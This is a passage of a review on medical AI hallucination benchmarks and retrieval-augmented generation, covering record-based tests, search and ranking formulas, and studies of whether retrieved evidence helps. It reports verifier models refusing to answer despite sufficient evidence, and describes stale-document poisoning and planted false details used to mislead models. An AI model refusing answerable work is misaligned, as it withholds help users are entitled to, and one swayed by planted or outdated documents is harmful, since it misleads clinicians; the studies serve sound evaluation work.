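*EHRNoteQA* (2024) tests models on questions about patients' hospital records, using discharge summaries from the MIMIC-IV research database. A question of this kind might be "Which anticoagulant was this patient taking after the first admission, and why did the doctors stop it before the second?" Earlier datasets drew each question from a single note, but some patients in *EHRNoteQA* have several admissions, so the model may need to combine documents. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to conversations with several turns and to answers grounded in evidence from the summaries.

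This is the closest of these designs to a faithfulness test, but a discharge summary is already a clinician's digest of a hospital stay. An agent working in a live record must also find the right note among hundreds and handle conflicting entries. A test with only answerable questions can't show whether the agent would abstain when the record doesn't contain the answer. And because the record is the reference, an answer that repeats a mistake in the record counts as correct.

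### Planted false details

Omar and colleagues (2025), at Mount Sinai in New York, deliberately put false details into the question. To give an invented example, a question might describe a patient with chest pain and a history of "Harlow-Brandt syndrome", which does not exist, and ask for a management plan. The model fails if it explains the syndrome or recommends treatment for it as though it were real. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* says that one made-up term could trigger a detailed, decisive answer about something fictional. A short caution in the prompt cut these errors nearly in half.

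A follow-up in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 used false medical advice instead of made-up terms. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) reports that the 20 models tested accepted errors more readily from realistic discharge notes than from social media conversations. HIT Consultant (2026) warns that a system summarizing records could pass on an earlier mistake by a person or another AI.

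A hallucination rate measured by planting false details in prompts applies only to prompts that contain one. As a hypothetical example, if 2% of real prompts contained a false detail and the model accepted half of them, the error would affect 1% of all answers. The test also needs a control group of prompts with real but rare conditions, because a system that questioned every unfamiliar term would accept no fake ones but would also question genuine diagnoses.

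### Kim and colleagues: 11 models and seven tasks

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim and colleagues, current version 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 11 models and seven tasks in medical reasoning and information retrieval. It measures the share of responses without a hallucination. The median was 76.6% for the seven general models and 51.3% for the four medical ones, a difference of about 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.7 to 31.3). The reported test statistic means that the general model did better than the medical one in 27 of the 28 possible pairings.

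Asking a model to reason step by step before answering significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 87.6% to over 97%. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, and the rest to other problems such as gaps in knowledge.

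Kim and colleagues' comparison of medical and general models mixes the effect of medical training with the effects of model size and age. Several of the medical models, such as MedAlpaca-13B, were small systems built on early versions of Meta's Llama, while the general models included much more recent products from OpenAI and Google. The data therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that safety comes more from broad knowledge and reasoning ability than from medical training.

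In another part of the study, seven annotators with medical training checked five models on 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The hallucination rate was 24.6% for GPT-4o when it put events in order, and 0% for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they suggested diagnoses. The cases date from 2000 to 2018, so the models may have seen the published diagnoses in training. Kim and colleagues also note a possible data discrepancy in the diagnosis results.

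Their survey also shows why denominators need checking. The current abstract reports 70 clinicians, of whom 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. The project page instead lists 75 respondents, including researchers, surveyed between September and December 2024. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 70 or 75, possibly because some respondents skipped questions. The survey shows that many respondents had encountered hallucinations at least once, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

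Kim and colleagues name only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer results do not form a simple trend. Lu and colleagues measured 29.1% for Claude-4-Sonnet, far worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure of under 3%, but they used questions designed to mislead. On HealthBench Professional, the clinical version of GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.4 alone, which suggests that adapting a strong general model to medicine can help.

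### A measurement from working hospitals

Bodanki and colleagues, in a medRxiv preprint from August 2026, evaluated a tool in everyday use across a seven-hospital health system, whereas benchmarks use questions chosen by researchers. The tool, made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, summarises records rather than answering free questions, but it also has to find facts in a long chart. AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026) describes its purpose as speeding up chart review for hospital inpatients. Epic says that clinicians use its inpatient and outpatient summaries more than 16 million times a month, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

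Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study of 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters. The researchers built an AI agent that split each summary into small factual units and looked for hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, or about seven of the 60 units in an average summary. Seven flags per summary is roughly ten times Stanford's 0.73 hallucinations per text, although the tools and counting methods differ.

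Yesil Science overstates the result by describing the flagged units as fabricated facts. The detector agreed with physicians on all but nine of the 295 units in the five test summaries (96.95%). If the same error pattern held elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be nearer 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, or nearer 15% if they were all missed hallucinations. The agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because with about 12% of units hallucinated, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with physicians on 88%. Five summaries are too few to determine the true rate.

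The tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Some of the rest were probably repetitive or irrelevant, so this figure does not measure how much important information the tool left out. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries had the same meaning, so checking one summary is little help in judging the next one for the same patient. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification.

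## How does an agent find medical evidence?

Epic's summariser drew on about one in 17 of a patient's notes, and an agent that answers from the medical literature uses a far smaller share of it. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes each answer from ten abstracts out of 25.5 million. In this approach, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for a question and gives them to the model to answer from.

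### Choosing the collection and cutting it into passages

PubMed abstracts cover most medical research, but an abstract usually gives a study's main result and omits details such as dose adjustments. Full papers include these details, but publishers restrict access to many papers. Guidelines give recommendations based on an assessment of many studies, drug labels give exact dosing rules, and the patient's record contains facts that no publication does. The open web is the most current source but also the least filtered.

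Searching a larger collection of documents does not always improve an agent's answers. In a preliminary test for *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), adding Wikipedia introduced noise without improving accuracy. Missing evidence is harder to fix than noise, however. *SoK* (2026), an overview of retrieval agents, points out that checking a draft against a collection cannot correct a claim if the collection lacks the right evidence.

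Software then cuts the documents into passages, because the models that index them can process only a limited amount of text at once. The limit in VerifAI is 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), but a title and abstract together averaged 650, so the developers split long abstracts at the sentence boundary nearest the limit. Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, cut medical textbooks within sections and ended every passage at a full stop. When they ignored the structure and cut at a fixed length, retrieval did about as well as no retrieval. A bad cut could separate the Eliquis label's list of criteria from the requirement to meet two of them, which would mislead an agent in the same way as an incomplete search snippet.

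### Searching by words

The older kind of search matches words. An index records which passages contain each word, and a formula scores the passages that share words with the question. The standard formula is BM25, short for "Best Matching 25". It adds up the following for each word in the question:

IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, L is the passage's length and L_avg is the average length. The settings k₁ and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF (inverse document frequency) measures how rare the word is, where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word:

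IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In a collection of 25.5 million abstracts, a drug name that appears in 1,000 of them has an inverse document frequency (IDF) of about 10.1, while a word that appears in half of them has an IDF of 0.7. A match on the drug name therefore counts about 15 times as much. Each further mention of a word adds less to the score. In a passage of average length, a second mention raises the word's contribution by 37.5%, and further mentions can't raise it above 2.2 times the contribution of a single mention. Long passages score lower for the same number of mentions because they are more likely to contain any given word by chance.

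BM25 finds exact drug names well but handles synonyms poorly. A question about a "heart attack" may share no useful word with a passage about "myocardial infarction". Abbreviations cause the opposite problem, because "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. PubMed's search engine handles some of these problems with MeSH, a controlled list of medical terms and their synonyms.

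### Searching by meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector d:

cosine similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator adjusts for their lengths. If each text had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The software computes the passages' vectors in advance, so it only has to embed the question when someone asks it.

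MedCPT, from 2023, is the best-known medical model that finds articles by comparing vectors. It has one encoder for queries and another for articles. Training on PubMed search logs pulled each query's vector towards those of the articles that users clicked and away from those of other articles. The model can thus learn that people who type "heart attack" want papers about myocardial infarction.

Training retrieval models on medical text seems to help less than one might expect. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) describes BM25 and general-purpose embeddings as still competitive in medicine. When Sultana and colleagues replaced a general embedding model with a medical one, accuracy on exam questions rose by an average of 0.10 percentage points.

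Košprdić and colleagues compared search methods on 5,049 biomedical questions for which experts had picked out the relevant PubMed articles. They measured mean average precision, which rises when a search returns more of the relevant articles and ranks them higher.

| Search method | Mean average precision | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Words (BM25) | 41.1% | 189 ms |
| Meaning (embeddings) | 26.1% | 254 ms |
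| Both combined | 42.5% | 442 ms |
| PubMed's own search | 15.3% | 698 ms |
| PubMed's own search with MeSH | 19.1% | 742 ms |

Search by meaning did much worse than search by words, but the embedding model was built for general web search, so the result is only weak evidence of how MedCPT would perform. PubMed's engine probably did poorly because it works best with keywords, and the queries were whole questions.

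### Merging two rankings

BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so a system that uses both needs a way to combine them. VerifAI divides each score by the highest score in its own list and takes a weighted sum, with 0.7 for words and 0.3 for meaning. Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only each passage's position in the lists:

fused score = sum over the lists of 1 / (k + rank)

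The constant k is usually 60. Suppose passage A ranks 4th by word match and 5th by meaning, while passage B ranks 1st by word match and 20th by meaning.

- A: 1/64 + 1/65 = 0.0310
- B: 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.0289

A wins because both methods rank it fairly high. With k = 0, B would win by 1.05 to 0.45. A large k therefore gives agreement between the methods more weight than a first place in one of them, which can rank a useful source too low. For example, the dosing section of a drug label might rank first by words but 20th by meaning, because a terse list of criteria doesn't read much like a question. It would then rank below a general article about apixaban.

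Merging BM25 with search by meaning helps in some collections and hurts in others. Gurushankar Saisudha and Bergler, in *Multi-System Biomedical QA with Post-Hoc Sentence Attribution for TREC BioGen*, added search by meaning to BM25 in two systems that answer from PubMed. Answer completeness rose from 76.0% to 82.7% in one and from 76.1% to 78.1% in the other. Sultana and colleagues found that adding BM25 to search by meaning lowered accuracy with textbooks.

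### Re-ranking and trimming

An embedding model processes the question and the passage separately, which is fast but loses detail. A re-ranker processes the two together and scores how well they match. This is too slow for millions of passages, so systems use it only on a shortlist. Sultana and colleagues re-ranked up to 150 candidates and passed the best six to the language model. Gurushankar Saisudha and Bergler used ColBERT, a compromise that needs less computation than a re-ranker. It keeps a vector for every word and matches each word of the question to the closest one in the passage.

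Sultana and colleagues tested 40 configurations on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, using two small language models. Comparing matched configurations gives the average effect of each step:

| Change to the pipeline | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Extra time for all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Add a re-ranker | +1.35 | 107 s |
| Add a rewritten query | +0.91 | 451 s |
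| Add BM25 to search by meaning | −1.85 | 3,080 s |
| Narrow the search to likely sections first | +0.03 | −21 s |

These effects are small compared with the 95% confidence interval for a single configuration, which spans about five points. The average gain from re-ranking also differs by model. Splitting the published results gives a gain of 2.3 points for Gemma 3, a general model, and 0.4 for Med42, a medical one. Perhaps the medical model was already better at ignoring irrelevant passages.

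Sultana and colleagues noticed that giving the model much more text could lower its accuracy. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment* reports a similar problem with raw passages, and its system uses a language model to condense 16 passages into five to eight points of evidence. These points are easier to use, but they can omit a condition stated in the original. A clinician who opens the source will then read something different from what the answering model was given.

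### Knowledge graphs and section summaries

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts, such as "apixaban – inhibits – factor Xa". An agent can follow the links from a drug to its target, and then to other drugs that affect that target. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (2025) describes some systems that insert relevant links from the Unified Medical Language System, a large US database of medical terms, into the model's input, and others that check each step of the model's reasoning against the graph. Simple links represent conditions poorly, though. For example, "apixaban – reduce dose for – raised creatinine" would repeat the mistake in the apixaban answer.

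The model can also read a short summary of each section of a document and choose which ones to open, much as a person uses a table of contents. For a drug label, it might open the dosage and interactions sections and read both in full, which avoids badly cut passages. The method fails if a summary omits the detail that matters. The nearest comparison in the study by Sultana and colleagues is the section filter, which had a negligible effect. But the filter selected sections by search score, so this result doesn't settle whether a model would choose better.

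### Searching in a loop

*SEMA-RAG* (Huang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) gives an exam question about a 62-year-old man in hospital after a stroke. On day 7 he develops a fever and a cough that brings up pus, and the task is to pick the bacterium most likely responsible. A single search returned passages about pneumonia caught outside hospital, and the model wrongly chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*.

The agent searches in a loop. It first identifies the type of question, the medical terms and the patient's circumstances, and puts them all into the query. It then searches and judges whether the evidence is sufficient. For a question about the cause of pneumonia, its first query included "hospital day 7", but the passages it retrieved did not distinguish causes by length of stay. The agent therefore wrote a new query comparing pneumonia acquired in hospital with pneumonia acquired elsewhere. The second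 search found that *Staphylococcus aureus* is a common cause when pneumonia starts five or more days after admission, and the agent answered correctly. If the agent reaches its search limit without finding the evidence it needs, it should abstain.

With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, the full system answered 89.95% of questions in this exam set correctly. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points without the repeated searches, 4.5 without the planning step and 3.5 without the final step that sorts the evidence before answering. Most of the benefit came within two rounds.

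Searching more times doesn't by itself make answers more accurate. The usual baseline is MedRAG, a single-search system that Xiong and colleagues released in 2024 with MIRAGE, a benchmark that includes exam and research questions. In the same test, MedRAG scored 77.1%, while a successor that always searches for three rounds scored 74.8%. SEMA-RAG uses about 19,500 tokens and takes 9.5 seconds per question, compared with 2,300 tokens and 3.2 seconds for MedRAG.

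### MedTrust-RAG and VeReaFine

*MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun et al., 2025) uses one model to verify the evidence and another to answer the question. The system searches PubMed abstracts, textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls and medical Wikipedia with BM25 and embedding models including MedCPT. It merges the results by reciprocal rank fusion and keeps the top 32 documents. The verifier then tries to write a chain of reasoning in which every statement cites one of these documents. If it can't, it reports that the evidence is insufficient and describes what is missing, and the system adds that description to the query and searches again. After at most three rounds, the second model answers from the verified reasoning.

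The researchers trained the verifier on more than 17,000 examples that contrasted well-supported reasoning with four kinds of bad output, including wrong citations and needless refusals. They then removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. The figures below are averages over three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64.1% | 72.7% |
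| Without repeated searches | 62.0% | 71.3% |
| Without the verifier's training | 60.6% | 70.0% |
| Without either | 59.7% | 68.7% |

Training the verifier helped more than searching again, probably because a second search is useful only if the verifier correctly identifies what the first one missed. Even after training, the verifier often misjudged what was missing. On one set of questions, the rate of refusals despite sufficient evidence, as measured by an automated check, was 49.1%, down from 63.3%.

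If all three rounds fail, the system answers from the model's memory instead of abstaining. Multiple-choice scoring rewards such guesses, but a clinician would need to know that the search had failed.

*VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025) also checks the answer after writing it. It retrieves ten passages and re-ranks them, then a verifier keeps the relevant ones and requests whatever is missing, for up to three rounds. A small model drafts an answer from the remaining passages. The verifier labels each claim as supported or unsupported, and the small model revises the unsupported ones.

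On questions that require finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning, VeReaFine identified 75.1% of the reasoning steps, compared with 50.8% for the small model alone and 82.6% for a medical model more than four times its size. These figures imply that errors fell by about half, not by the 26% claimed in the abstract. The contest allowed only three entries, so Phasook and colleagues could not test the system without its verifier, and the gain might come entirely from retrieval.

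Both systems rely on a model to judge when it has enough evidence. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) notes that a search loop can end because the agent chose to finish, reached a limit or started repeating its queries, and none of these is a calibrated measure of confidence. *Self-MedRAG* (2026) adds that general signs of sufficiency may not reflect clinical requirements. For the apixaban question, a general-purpose critic might accept the dosing criteria and the three patient values as sufficient even though the system had not checked for interacting drugs. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes a more explicit rule for non-medical questions, under which the system abstains if key parts of the question remain unsupported at the last round and recent searches have mostly returned unhelpful evidence.

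### Outdated guidance

Medical advice changes, but old documents stay in the collection. For example, doctors once routinely gave beta blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but guidance has since moved away from this. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 such reversals, 87 of them medical, and tested what happens when a model that knows the current answer receives a document with the old one. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without retrieval, but changed 74 of those answers when given a single outdated document with each question.

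Instructing a model to follow a document that conflicts with its prior knowledge makes the problem worse. Many of the tests included this instruction, and developers give RAG systems a similar one to prevent hallucination. Even without it, outdated documents overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's.

Printing dates on the documents had little effect. But explicitly stating in the text when the old advice had stopped applying led a large Qwen model to switch to the current answer in all 50 test cases, and a large Llama model to do so in at least 47. Re-ranking in favour of newer documents lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but incorrect dates could make outdated documents rank higher. Developers would therefore do better to record when each guideline expired and what replaced it.

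Current guidelines can also conflict. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that diagnostic thresholds and approved drugs vary by country, and that models trained mostly on US text may default to US practice. *ARCagent* (2026), a system for questions about chronic fatigue syndrome, keeps a register of which sources conflict and on which claims. It uses the register when ranking evidence, so the answering model doesn't have to detect conflicts on its own.

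### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for serious errors or misconduct, but the text of a retracted paper still matches a query as well as before. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, gave nine free AI tools five tasks on each of 15 retracted papers, such as summarising the topic and stating whether the paper had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight papers. Three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did this for none. SciSpace included the retracted paper without a warning in 8 of 15 topic overviews. The answers date from mid-2025, so newer versions may do better.

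A tool can appear careful because it searches badly. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, ChatGPT based 74 of 93 answers about stem cell research on retracted papers, while Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. But ChatGPT was also the best at finding the specific paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may simply have missed the retracted papers.

An agent should look up whether a paper has been retracted rather than rely on a model's memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models about 161 well-known retracted articles, and they wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. A stored copy of PubMed can also miss retractions. VerifAI's copy ends in February 2024, so it lacks later retraction notices unless someone updates it. In September 2026, the journal *Cureus* retracted a review of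 AI agents in healthcare. The notice, *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026), reports that 25 of the review's 35 studies matched no identifiable source. An agent using an index from August 2026 would still treat the review as sound.

### Weak studies and the wrong patients

Similarity scores measure whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, so a careless study can score as highly as a rigorous one. In *VERIRAG*, Mohole, Choi and colleagues (2025) call RAG systems "methodologically blind" for this reason. Developers can filter by study design, for instance by preferring randomised trials to case reports, but this does not show whether a trial was well run.

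Good evidence may also be about the wrong patients. The Eliquis label recommends 10 mg twice daily for the first week of treating a blood clot in the leg or lung. That passage closely matches "apixaban dose", but the dose is twice the correct one for the patient with atrial fibrillation. Query rewriting can make such mix-ups more likely. Sultana and colleagues' prompt removes patient details that do not appear in textbooks, which helps with exam questions about disease mechanisms but could discard the facts that determine a dose. SEMA-RAG instead adds the patient's circumstances to the query.

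Another approach is to check for a match after the search. Mottin, Mottaz and colleagues, in *SIB Text-Mining group at TREC BioGen 2025*, told a model to accept an abstract as support only if the population, context and outcome all matched the claim. Runs with this prompt found supporting citations with 36% to 40% precision, compared with 52% for a simple keyword baseline. The search method and the model also differed from the baseline, so the prompt may not have caused the drop. *PACE-RAG* (2026) compares a proposed prescription with what doctors prescribed for similar patients. This takes the individual patient into account, but it would also approve a common prescribing mistake.

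## Does retrieved evidence make answers more accurate?

Retrieval improves an answer only if the search finds the right evidence and the model uses it. When the answer is in one short document that the system can reliably find, retrieval has cut hallucination rates by three-quarters or more. When the system has to search millions of passages, the benefit is often small, and strong models can do worse with retrieval than without it.

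### An audit of every stage

Most studies of retrieval compare only the final answers. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tracked the evidence from the search to the answer. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both released in 2024, answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients using an online consultation service, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

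For each question, the researchers listed the "must-have statements", the individual facts that an adequate answer needs. They drew all 1,924 statements from answers written by experts. Nine medical students and nine residents or fellows made 80,482 judgements about which passages contained these facts, which passages the models cited, and whether the answers were true and complete. Those who rated the answers did not know which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

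In a typical search setup, MedCPT retrieved 16 passages per question from a collection that combined PubMed, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. Only 21.8% of the passages contained a must-have fact, and for 31% of questions none did. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the facts an answer needed. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received and Llama about a quarter, and most of the passages they cited were irrelevant.

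Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers in which every statement was factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The exact size of GPT-4o's drop is uncertain because it amounts to 12 answers out of 200 and reviewers agreed only moderately about which statements were factual. The share of individual statements that were factual fell by less than two percentage points for each model. Llama's coverage of the must-have facts also fell by 5.3 percentage points.

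### How missing and irrelevant passages do damage

Irrelevant passages can put false or useless content into an answer. GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study of how the body processes the drug that used this dose but did not examine its safety. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. Llama's statements were factual 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% of the time when they cited an irrelevant one. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o (97.1% and 95.2%).

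Missing passages cause omissions. Kim, Sohn and colleagues compared how many must-have facts each model covered without and with retrieval, giving half credit for partial coverage:

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
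| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

When the search missed a fact, the models became less likely to mention it, even though they had often done so from memory. The models seem to focus on what the passages cover. For example, a model that knows both halves of the apixaban rule might leave out the requirement for two criteria if every retrieved passage discusses only creatinine.

The difference between the first two rows is partly circular, because an answer that states a fact is more likely to cite the passage containing it. The last row doesn't have this problem, since the search happens before the model writes anything.

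Retrieving relevant passages does not always make answers more accurate. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) selected 100 research questions for which every search method had found the necessary information, according to an LLM judge. With passages from BM25, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 41% to 66%, but Qwen2.5 72B's fell from 38% to 35%. Adding 20 unrelated documents then cut Llama's accuracy to 26%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing randomly between the three possible answers (yes, no and maybe).

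Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that retrieval usually changed the scores of five open models by no more than one or two points across ten datasets. The source of the passages also made little difference. On three sets of exam questions, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 86.4% without retrieval, 86.9% with PubMed abstracts and 86.5% with posts from Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer website. The model was probably answering mostly from memory, although the researchers did not measure this directly.

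### Repairing the pipeline

Kim, Sohn and colleagues then tried to fix both problems. To find more of the missing evidence, their system has the model draft an answer without retrieval, then searches with that draft instead of the question. A draft that names the disease will match a passage about it well, even when the question lists symptoms and may share few words with the passage. To remove irrelevant passages, the system uses a small Llama model trained on the experts' relevance judgements. If this filter removes every passage, the model answers without any.

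The researchers tested the repaired pipeline on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks and 1,278 published cases from the *JAMA* journals. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

| Model | Benchmarks, ordinary retrieval | Benchmarks, repaired | *JAMA* cases, ordinary retrieval | *JAMA* cases, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
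| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

On the benchmarks, the repaired pipeline beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models in the full comparison. It also beat answering without retrieval for all but the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5.4 scored one point lower with the repaired pipeline than without retrieval, but that is within the margin of error, so the pipeline may have had no real effect on it. The model's losses with ordinary retrieval are too large for the margin of error to explain.

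Strong models have less to gain from retrieval because they have fewer wrong answers for it to correct and more right answers for it to spoil. Suppose retrieval corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 3% of its right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 8.5 points, but one that starts at 90% loses 0.7 points. The real trade-off is probably even less favourable for strong models, since the facts they don't know tend to be specialised and so harder to find.

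Using a draft answer as the query can also reinforce a mistake. In one case, the model's draft favoured parvovirus B19 as the cause of a child's illness. The system then searched for evidence about parvovirus and missed the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne bacterial infection. Even with the filter, 36.3% of the passages cited by the repaired system were irrelevant when experts checked a sample of the *JAMA* answers.

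The most realistic test used 2,019 dermatology records from hospitals in Connecticut. With the repaired pipeline, the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B's first diagnosis matched the record was 10.5 percentage points higher than without retrieval. For the 70B model, it was 5.3 points higher. Privacy restrictions prevented testing GPT-5.4 on these records. Dermatologists also reviewed the 8B model's lists of diagnoses for 40 of the patients. The model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases each with no retrieval, ordinary retrieval and the repaired pipeline.

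Agents that search repeatedly might do better, but Kim, Sohn and colleagues did not test them. In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026), an open model averaged 72.8% on four benchmarks without retrieval, 76.1% with one round of retrieval and 78.6% with the full system, which can search for several rounds. But the model was fairly weak, so this result doesn't show whether repeated searching would help a stronger one like GPT-5.4.

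### Large benefits from a guideline and from drug labels

Retrieval seems to help on average. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of biomedical studies with a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval. An effect of that size would raise a model's accuracy from 70% to about 76%.

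Their own experiment found a much larger effect on hallucination. Five models answered 50 questions about the German guideline on mouth cancer, with and without passages from the guideline. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each response with a reference answer taken from the guideline and flagged made-up details and claims that contradicted the reference or established knowledge. The share of answers with a hallucination was 42% without the passages and 4% with them.

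| Model | Answers with a hallucination, without → with the guideline | Gain in accuracy (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% → 4% | +0.94 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% → 4% | +0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% → 6% | +0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% → 2% | +0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 28% → 4% | +0.30 |

The accuracy gains were again smaller for the strongest models, and those for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant. But hallucinations became much rarer for all five models. An answer that is right except for one invented detail still gets a high accuracy score, so hallucinations can fall without accuracy rising much. Retrieval also shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264, which left less room for errors, but hallucinations were still rarer after the researchers adjusted for length.

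Three surgeons also rated the answers, with citations removed to hide which ones had used the guideline. But when the researchers asked them to guess, 98.5% of the guesses were right, so their ratings may reflect what they expected of retrieval. The judge's scores agreed closely with the surgeons' ratings, but this doesn't rule out a shared bias. Vollmer and colleagues put the most weight on the system's logs, where the search had a recall of 92% for the relevant guideline sections. This is good evidence that the search worked, but it doesn't show that the answers were true.

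The 42% starting point is also uncertain. In an earlier round, the surgeons flagged hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline and in 7.3% of those from a version of GPT-5 with access to it. The judge later flagged 36% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, under a similar definition. Vollmer and colleagues caution against comparing the two rounds directly, but the gap is so large that the absolute rates probably depend heavily on the grader.

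Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, used Qwen3-14B to look for problems in 213 prescriptions at a Shanghai hospital. The system looked up each drug in a database by its hospital drug code, rather than by similarity search, and copied the relevant parts of the package insert into the prompt. If the code had no match, the system alerted the pharmacist instead of returning the nearest drug.

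Without the inserts, the model hallucinated when reviewing 42 prescriptions (19.7%). Nineteen of these cases involved wrong dosing advice, 16 involved invented drug interactions and seven involved false statements about what a drug is for. With the inserts, the model hallucinated on 10 prescriptions (4.7%). Eight of those 10 cases concerned drug interactions, perhaps because the model had to combine inserts that each describe a single drug.

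Two junior pharmacists caught 98% of the inappropriate prescriptions with the system and 55% without it. They also accepted five of its 15 false alarms. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retrieval, because the pharmacists never used the model without the inserts. The system also had no access to laboratory results, so for apixaban it could supply the two-criteria rule but not the patient's creatinine.

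Retrieval does not always improve answers, even on a narrow topic. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies with opposite results. In one, retrieval eliminated hallucinations in answers about the contrast agents used in medical scans. In the other, which tested questions about antibiotics to prevent a heart infection, retrieval lowered the accuracy of two commercial models and left the accuracy of a third model about the same.

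### Retrieval or further training?

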